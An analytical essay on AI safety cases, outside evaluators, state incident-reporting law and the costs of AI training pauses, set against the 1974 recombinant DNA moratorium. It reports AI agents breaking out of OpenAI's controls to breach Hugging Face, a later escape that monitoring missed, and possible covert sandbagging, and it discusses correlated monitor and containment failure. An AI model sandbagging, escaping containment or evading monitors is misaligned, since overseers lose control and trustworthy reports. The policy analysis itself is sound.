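In an early comparison of the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, METR found that all three planned to test models during training and set conditions for halting development if their safeguards were inadequate. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their policies.

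*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the online forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's commitment to make an "affirmative case" about models that pursue goals of their own. Anthropic would have had to identify the most immediate risks and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. This resembles a safety case, but the requirement would have applied only once a model reached a certain ability in AI research. OpenAI's proposal would instead require documents before a developer continued any frontier RL run.

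Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the promises it made in 2025 are a poor guide to what it must do now. Google DeepMind requires internal councils to approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, but its measures against misuse still apply to release, not to further training.

### How AI safety cases depart from engineering practice

Feakins and colleagues, who work on the safety of engineered systems and on law at the University of York, doubt that most AI safety cases should be called safety cases. They argue that the method's record in industries such as nuclear power, the usual justification in papers on the subject, is relevant only if AI developers also adopt the techniques behind that record.

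The main difference they find is timing. Most of the AI work they reviewed is about whether to release a finished model, and the argument for safety is that tests found nothing dangerous. A proper safety case would also cover earlier decisions, such as whether to remove dangerous biology from the training data or whether to adopt a design whose reasoning people cannot follow.

They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. If the evidence is that a model failed every hacking test, the author still has to explain why the model could not have failed on purpose, and why attackers with better tools could not succeed where the testers did not. OpenAI found that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging by Astra, which would make the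 first explanation difficult.

Another concern is the practice of writing separate cases for separate parts of development, since decisions in one part affect the others. A small calculation shows how this can mislead. If containment fails in one attempt out of 100, and the monitor misses one attempt in 20, the chance that both fail is

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

or one in 2,000, provided the failures are independent. But a model clever enough to get through the barrier may also be better at hiding from the monitor. If every attempt that defeated the barrier also escaped notice, the chance would be one in 100. Two cases written by different teams could each be correct and still leave the company with an estimate that is 20 times too low.

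OpenAI's guidelines address part of this criticism, because they would require developers to produce evidence during training. However, they cover only RL, so earlier choices of data and design could still go unexamined. The November account does connect the three stages, and OpenAI reviews monitoring alerts from internal deployment before it releases its most capable models.

AI developers can also reply that the comparison with aircraft is too demanding, because engineers can calculate the load on a wing but nobody can yet calculate what a large model will do. This is a good reason to expect weaker safety cases for AI, but a weak case still justifies less confidence than a strong one. Developers should state in the safety case where they are uncertain because they cannot make such a calculation.

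### Paper safety

Even a safety case with all the right parts can be worthless if the people who write it set out to confirm what they already believe. Safety engineers call this "paper safety". In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who produced it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and treated the work as ticking boxes.

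Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, has a related objection. As Feakins and colleagues summarise it, he fears that writing safety cases harms people's judgement, and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. Anyone who has to argue that a run is safe has a reason to look for supporting evidence and to stop looking once they have enough. Feakins and colleagues reply that writing a good case is itself a way to gather evidence about risk throughout development. A developer could reduce the bias by paying a second team, with the same access to the evidence, to argue that the run should stop.

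### The developer as judge of its own case

OpenAI's own staff, leaders and board committee decide whether a safety case is good enough, whereas a nuclear operator has to persuade a regulator. In September 2026, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November and said their work would complement its safety cases.

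Apollo Research is to place six people in the company for four months. They will examine four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developers:

1. Training did not reward such behaviour.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. No model has attempted it during internal use.
4. Staff could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims could serve as the sub-claims of a safety case. Apollo has no product of its own to release. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far. Transluce will assess the tests that OpenAI uses to judge alignment and will have access to some of OpenAI's safety case documents. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models.

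The thezvi blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. The assessors have no access to the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of them will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. METR's assessment is narrower than the one it proposed, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

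OpenAI says it needs to balance access against security and confidentiality. That is reasonable, since an assessor with the same access as an employee could leak the same secrets. Its agreement with Apollo has some useful protections. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how a removal affects its conclusions. However, Apollo needs formal confirmation from OpenAI before it can publish anything it learned only from conversations with employees. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, Apollo can report the refusal but not what the finding was.

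Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed went further, arguing that the new arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wanted. They had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate after Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer.

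The dispute is partly about safety culture, meaning how people in an organisation treat bad news and those who bring it. OpenAI said it dismissed the employees for improperly sharing information in connection with an outside safety project. Fair or not, thezvi expects the decision to make other employees more cautious about talking to assessors. This would weaken every safety case the company writes, because the people writing it depend on colleagues to report evidence against a claim. The dismissed employees may have their own reasons to criticise the company, but their complaint about limited access matches the published terms.

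Feakins and colleagues criticise an earlier paper for implying that arguments about an organisation's culture are relevant only to systems of low ability. They suspect these arguments matter more for powerful, poorly understood systems, since the people who run them have more opportunity to do harm by ignoring a warning. OpenAI's rule that any employee can report an incident should help, and outsiders could judge its effect better if the company published how many reports it received and how many it investigated.

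### State law on models used internally

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives the state some information about models that companies have not released. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of these risks. The law does not require them to prove that a training run is safe or to get permission to continue it.

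In May, OpenAI (2026) published its framework for this law and for European rules. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally, where the concern is that they might circumvent oversight.

California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
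- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to bring out such deception does not count.

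The July breach injured nobody, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so the first three descriptions do not fit. The fourth comes closer, because OpenAI's agents defeated the company's controls. OpenAI could argue that the agents broke through software without deceiving anyone at the company, or that the breach did not show a higher risk of catastrophe. A regulator might answer that the exception for tests should not apply, because ExploitGym tested hacking and was not meant to make agents subvert OpenAI's own controls. This uncertainty may explain why Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, said only that the breach "seemingly" fell outside the reporting duties.

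His assessment also covered New York and Illinois law. New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but it could not have required a report in July 2026 because it does not take effect until January 2027. A shorter deadline would not have helped anyway if the breach did not count as an incident.

Rules that require reports only after a death or injury miss many of the events a developer could learn most from, such as the agents' first escapes in May. A legislature could require confidential reports whenever a model leaves its test environment without permission, regardless of the damage. Officials would receive some trivial reports, and developers would have to spend time preparing them.

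In a statement reported on 1 December 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested a broader duty. Under shared standards, developers would prove that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set level of ability. OpenAI would measure ability partly by perplexity, a measure of word prediction that it had also reported for GPT-2. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because the figures come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

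## What pausing research costs: recombinant DNA in the 1970s and AI training in 2026

A developer that has to show a training run is safe before continuing it will sometimes fail and have to stop. Molecular biologists made a similar choice in 1974, when they put off some of their own experiments because nobody knew how dangerous they were. Half a century later, we can judge fairly well what the biologists lost by waiting and whether they needed to wait. OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their research in 2026, and outsiders know much less about what those pauses sacrificed.

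### The moratorium of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1974, they had put genes from toads and fruit flies into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which copied the foreign genes as it multiplied. Strains of this bacterium live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. A researcher who accidentally swallowed a few altered bacteria might therefore spread a new gene that no one could contain.

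In July 1974, eleven American scientists published a letter about this in the journal Science. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked researchers throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not already have;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that might cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

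They advised care with other animal DNA but did not ask anyone to stop using it. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments would be delayed or might never happen. Several of them, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had helped develop the technique, so they were delaying their own work.

Unlike OpenAI's delay of GPT-2, the moratorium also had a condition for ending. Researchers would wait until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards and settle the open questions. To begin this work, Berg and colleagues asked for a programme of experiments on the hazards and an international meeting early the following year.

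### Asilomar and the guidelines of 1976

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. According to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, 155 people attended, 21 of them journalists. The organisers mainly invited scientists who were doing or considering such research, along with experts on its hazards. On the last day, participants argued over a draft statement section by section and voted by a show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could go ahead with suitable precautions.

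The main precaution was containment that matched the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, described four levels of risk, from minimal to high. Minimal-risk experiments needed little more than standard microbiology practice, while high-risk ones needed a sealed laboratory with airlocks and waste treatment. They still wanted to defer a few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous microbes.

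Researchers could also contain experiments biologically, by using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. This would protect people even if somebody dropped a flask. At Asilomar, some participants spent their free time designing such bacteria. AI developers have no close equivalent, because a model that escapes from a sandbox keeps its capabilities.

In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, issued detailed guidelines. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* notes that Asilomar was their model. Scientists with NIH grants had to work at one of four levels of physical containment (P1 to P4) and use weakened bacteria for the riskier experiments. Private companies could choose whether to comply. The NIH began to relax the guidelines substantially in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary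 laboratory precautions.

### What the biologists' caution cost

The moratorium lasted seven months and covered a small part of the field, so it probably did little to hinder research. The guidelines that followed hindered it more. In *Invisible Frontiers* (1987), a history of the race to make human insulin, Stephen Hall describes how Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard needed a P4 laboratory in 1978 and had to borrow one at Porton Down, a British military research centre. The trip failed because a rat gene had contaminated the team's material. Genentech, which Boyer co-founded, used an artificial gene, for which the guidelines were less strict, and announced its success that September.

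Patients lost little in this case. Another team had succeeded, and people with diabetes already had insulin from pigs and cattle. Cancer researchers probably lost more, because the NIH kept tight limits on work with tumour viruses until 1979. James Watson soon regretted signing the 1974 letter.

The guidelines even delayed the evidence scientists needed to relax them. Researchers needed a P4 laboratory before they could test whether bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour virus could infect mice. In 1979, they reported that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. If people pause research to learn about a danger, they should first do the experiments that measure it.

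The feared harms did not appear. Berg wrote in the journal Nature in 2008 that none of the countless experiments with recombinant DNA had, as far as anyone knew, endangered public health. As with GPT-2, this could mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was small. But here we can tell the difference, because scientists went on to do far more of these experiments with far less containment, and still no epidemic followed. Together with the mouse tests, this suggests that the original fear was exaggerated for most experiments. The signatories could not have known that in 1974, and finding out more was worth a seven-month delay.

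Critics have complained more about what the scientists left out. The programme at Asilomar included a session on ethical and legal concerns, but most of the discussion was about how altered bacteria might escape by accident. The participants hardly considered misuse, and largely set aside biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. In the same decade, the Soviet Union secretly began to apply genetic engineering to weapons, which containment rules for well-meaning laboratories could not have prevented.

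Other critics objected to who had made the decision. US Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. In 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, consulted residents instead. Its council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for about seven months, roughly the length of the whole moratorium, while a panel of residents studied the question. The panel reached nearly the same conclusion as the biologists, recommending that the research continue with a few extra conditions.

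### The AI pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic made several decisions in 2026 that the press described as pauses. They differed a good deal in what stopped:

| Date in 2026 | Developer | What stopped | Condition or length |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July breach | OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Staff cleared each kind of work separately |
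| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | RL training of the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller runs and tests first |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks |
| After 20 September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | A confirmed repair and further attacks by testers |
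| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled |
| Reported by 1 December | Anthropic | The first phase of training new models | At least six weeks |

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the August pause was the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its development over safety. The pause followed the breach of Hugging Face and the first signs that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, but OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the breach. OpenAI said in its announcement that it used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them as an intruder would, and extend its monitoring. It moved safety and alignment work to the improved environments first, which avoided the mistake that had delayed the mouse experiments. OpenAI resumed its largest run on 28 August, four days before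 it formally classified Astra as Critical.

The second pause came only weeks later, after the escape of 20 September disproved part of OpenAI's safety case. OpenAI said it had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. An automatic shut-off had also failed. OpenAI paused work with its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. The biologists had also set a condition for resuming. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, had argued in August that a slowdown should last until a developer meets a safety standard, instead of for a fixed time.

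GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate case because OpenAI cancelled it after training it. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. In an interview that thezvi mentions, Altman treated the cancellation as normal business, since users would not have liked the model. OpenAI hopes to reuse the underlying model for further RL training, so it has not lost the whole investment. Customers also had a recent alternative, since GPT-6 Astra had been released less than a month before the cancellation.

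In August, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that it could continue with its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By the end of the month, however, it announced the partial pauses listed above in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Anthropic later delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any safety incident.

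### Published and unpublished costs

OpenAI's most precise figure is still 20% more computing for the models it monitors, but it has not said how much of its computing this monitoring covers. If the monitoring covered a tenth, total computing would rise by 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, and if it covered half, by 10%. The Next Web reports that a spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers.

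Experts whom Fortune consulted estimated that OpenAI used between $4 million and $15 million worth of computing to investigate the Hugging Face breach, a small sum for a company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing infrastructure. Forlini adds that outsiders cannot know the total.

OpenAI has described the rest only in words. In August it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes a "real competitive cost" from the September stop. OpenAI has not published the hours its engineers spent, the revenue it lost or how late each project will be. Anthropic has not published the cost of its six-week delay either. Both companies are also preparing to sell shares to the public, so they have reason to appear careful. OpenAI has a further reason to stress the competitive cost, since it uses this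 to argue that its rivals should follow the same rules.

Nobody has estimated what the public lost. A pause might have delayed a useful scientific result by two weeks, or the researchers might have obtained it with an older model.

### When a pause pays

A pause is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents exceeds the benefits people give up plus the expected harm from losing ground to less careful rivals:

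*prH* > *bt* + *seH*

Here *p* is the chance that continuing leads to a severe accident, *r* is the share of this chance that the pause removes, and *H* is the size of the harm. The benefits forgone are *b* per month for *t* months. The pause also raises the chance that a less careful rival takes the lead by *s*, and such a rival is more likely to cause the accident by *e*. Moving the last term to the left gives

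*H*(*pr* − *se*) > *bt*

The formula excludes sales that a company loses to a rival by pausing, because the rival gains that money and it is not a loss to the public as a whole.

Suppose that *p* is 1%, *r* is 30% and *H* is $100 billion. The pause lasts half a month, and each month of delay costs $200 million in lost benefits. It raises the chance that a less careful rival leads by 2 percentage points, and that rival's chance of an accident is 5 points higher. All these numbers are invented. The pause then has a net value of

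$100 billion × (0.01 × 0.3 − 0.02 × 0.05) − $100 million = $100 million

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were:

| Input | Low value | Net value ($ million) | High value | Net value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident, *p* | 0.1% | −170 | 10% | +2,800 |
| Share of the chance removed, *r* | 10% | −100 | 60% | +400 |
| Size of the harm, *H* | $10 billion | −80 | $1,000 billion | +1,900 |
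| Benefits forgone per month, *b* | $100 million | +150 | $400 million | 0 |
| Extra chance that a careless rival leads, *s* | 0% | +200 | 10% | −300 |

The chance of an accident has the largest effect, partly because it varies by a factor of 100 in the table. That range is reasonable, since nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability. This uncertainty strengthens the case for the pause. If *p* is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, its average is 3.7%, and the pause is worth $910 million. Most of that value comes from the one-in-three chance that *p* is 10%.

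The lost benefits, which companies talk about most, matter less here because the pause is short. If it lasted a year without preventing any more harm, the lost benefits would be $2.4 billion and would outweigh the harm prevented. This is a reason to end a pause when the work that justified it is done.

When *s* is 10%, the pause adds more risk through the rival than it removes at home, because 0.1 × 0.05 is larger than 0.01 × 0.3. A larger possible harm then makes the pause worse. Two people who agree on how terrible a catastrophe would be can therefore still disagree about pausing, because one expects a careless rival to catch up and the other does not.

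### Waiting for information

A pause helps if people use the time to repair a safeguard or learn something that could change their decision, but the delay alone does not remove the danger. In 1974, the year of the moratorium, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping an option open has a value of its own when a decision cannot be reversed and better information is on its way.

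Take a training run that will be worth $3 billion if it goes well and has a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of permanent damage instead. Leaving rivals aside, the expected value of continuing at once, in billions of dollars, is

0.99 × 3 − 0.01 × 100 = 1.97

This looks like a good investment. But suppose that a half-month pause costs $0.1 billion, and that tests during the pause would expose 30% of dangerous runs, which the developer would then cancel. The expected value of waiting is

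0.99 × 3 − 0.007 × 100 − 0.1 = 2.17

Waiting is better by $200 million, even though the developer will probably find nothing and continue as planned. Continuing would be better if the tests could expose only 5% of dangerous runs, or if the developer could repair nine-tenths of the damage afterwards. In the second case, continuing would be worth 2.87 and waiting 2.80.

The biologists' moratorium fits this reasoning well, because they expected to learn a good deal from a conference within months and the harm they feared could have been permanent. OpenAI also had specific work to complete during its August pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses much the same reasoning to explain why he opposed a pause in 2023 and favours a slowdown now. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control,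 and compares studying them for this purpose to learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, so he thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

### Precaution as a source of risk

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should guard against a serious danger before they have proof of it. Under a weaker version, which governments adopted at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to do something new to prove first that it is safe.

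Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because precautions create risks too. A regulator that delays a new drug protects some patients from side effects and leaves others without treatment. Under a strict reading of the principle, the regulator may neither approve the drug nor delay it. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the dangers. Patients harmed by a drug can complain in public, but nobody can identify those who died because it came late.

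AI has the same problem on a larger scale if its supporters are right. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI would one day save a million lives a year, to use an illustrative figure, a pause that delayed all of that benefit by two weeks would lead to about 38,000 more deaths. Two weeks without RL training at one company would delay only a small part of the benefit, but a worldwide halt of several years could lead to millions more deaths.

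This objection is strong against pausing without considering the drawbacks, but weaker against pauses like those of 1974 and 2026, which were short and covered particular kinds of work. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophic and irreversible harm, as long as people also consider the precautions' drawbacks and the new risks they bring. The calculation above applies this advice, and with some inputs it favours continuing rather than pausing.

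### The argument against acting alone

A company that pauses alone bears the whole commercial cost of a safety benefit that everyone shares. It also cannot be sure that its rivals are careful. Anthropic relied on this argument when it dropped its pledge to pause, and OpenAI complains that it stopped work in September without knowing whether other laboratories followed similar standards.

Donald Trump, the US president, applies the argument to countries. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that he has rejected calls for a slowdown, arguing that China could then get ahead, and that his adviser David Sacks considers the fear of human extinction exaggerated. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump's summary, "whoever wins AI wins". In the terms of the calculation, Trump is saying that *s* is high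 and that the rival would be dangerous.

Alberto disagrees about the first part. He thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the most advanced research and that China is too far behind to overtake them during a modest slowdown. Which of them is right depends on how long the slowdown lasts and how quickly Chinese developers can copy American work. Amodei wants to protect the American lead during a slowdown by restricting sales of advanced chips to China and guarding models against theft, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains.

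Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed a general slowdown for a different reason. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that he considered it unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of a model over safety and security concerns. If each company holds back its unsafe models, there may be little need to slow down the safe ones. But this depends on every company recognising a dangerous model in time, and OpenAI took months to understand what its agents were doing before the July breach.

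### Proposals for a shared slowdown

In his September essay, Amodei proposes measures that would bind rivals too: outside evaluators inside every leading company, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement with authoritarian governments. He wants slower progress but not a complete halt to training. Shared rules would bring *s* close to zero among the companies that followed them. In the example above, this would raise the value of the pause from $100 million to $200 million, and it would matter far more if rivals were close behind.

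In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five elements for a law, including a speed limit on AI systems that develop their own successors. Public agencies or licensed examiners could block a model's training or release. According to Diario TI, a developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. The wait would give evaluators time to find faults while few people depended on the model, but because its length is fixed, it could be too long for a harmless model and too short for a dangerous one.

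Hours after this essay appeared, on 30 November, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's proposal for common safety thresholds. They want developers to agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to raise those limits as safety methods improve. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand it. Before passing the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor its models. OpenAI says common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind.

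The two plans differ mainly in who decides. OpenAI would rely on an agreement between laboratories, while Amodei wants a law. In September, OpenAI had separately proposed international standards, stressing that these would not automatically require licences or government approval, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. A voluntary agreement can start sooner than a law, but a company that expects to gain from breaking it can leave, and the companies most likely to leave are the ones whose conduct the others fear. The biologists could rely on a voluntary moratorium for seven months partly because they could recognise one another's work when it appeared in print, whereas an AI company can train a model in secret and sell it later.

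An agreement between companies may also be illegal. Lawyers have warned that American courts could treat a joint slowdown as a restriction of output, which competition law forbids. Amodei wants the government to consider an exemption for safety, while Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thinks none is needed. InfoCom reports that Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller AI company, suspects the leaders could use such rules to preserve their lead. His concern is reasonable, because a limit on progress protects whoever is ahead when it begins. The rules could reduce this effect by applying only above a set level of ability, which smaller companies could still work to reach.

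China's government would eventually have to accept the plan, and the first reaction was hostile. The Global Times, a state newspaper, called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The White House and Beijing have since agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. But reporting accidents is much easier than verifying that neither side is training a forbidden model.

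Some critics think Amodei asks for too little. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, argues that Anthropic's own racing encourages its rivals to race, and that its safety standards are too low to make up for this. Amodei admits that staying ahead speeds up the whole field, but says a leading company has more power to make its rivals adopt good practices.

After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested a form of restraint that would not need a treaty or a law. Anthropic had the strongest models at the time, so it could hold back its next large models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released a major upgrade or another developer caught up. These exceptions would keep *s* low, because Anthropic would resume before it lost much of its lead. For legal reasons, thezvi advised against announcing the plan. But if Anthropic said nothing, OpenAI could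 not know that its own caution had led to the delay, and would have less reason to remain cautious.
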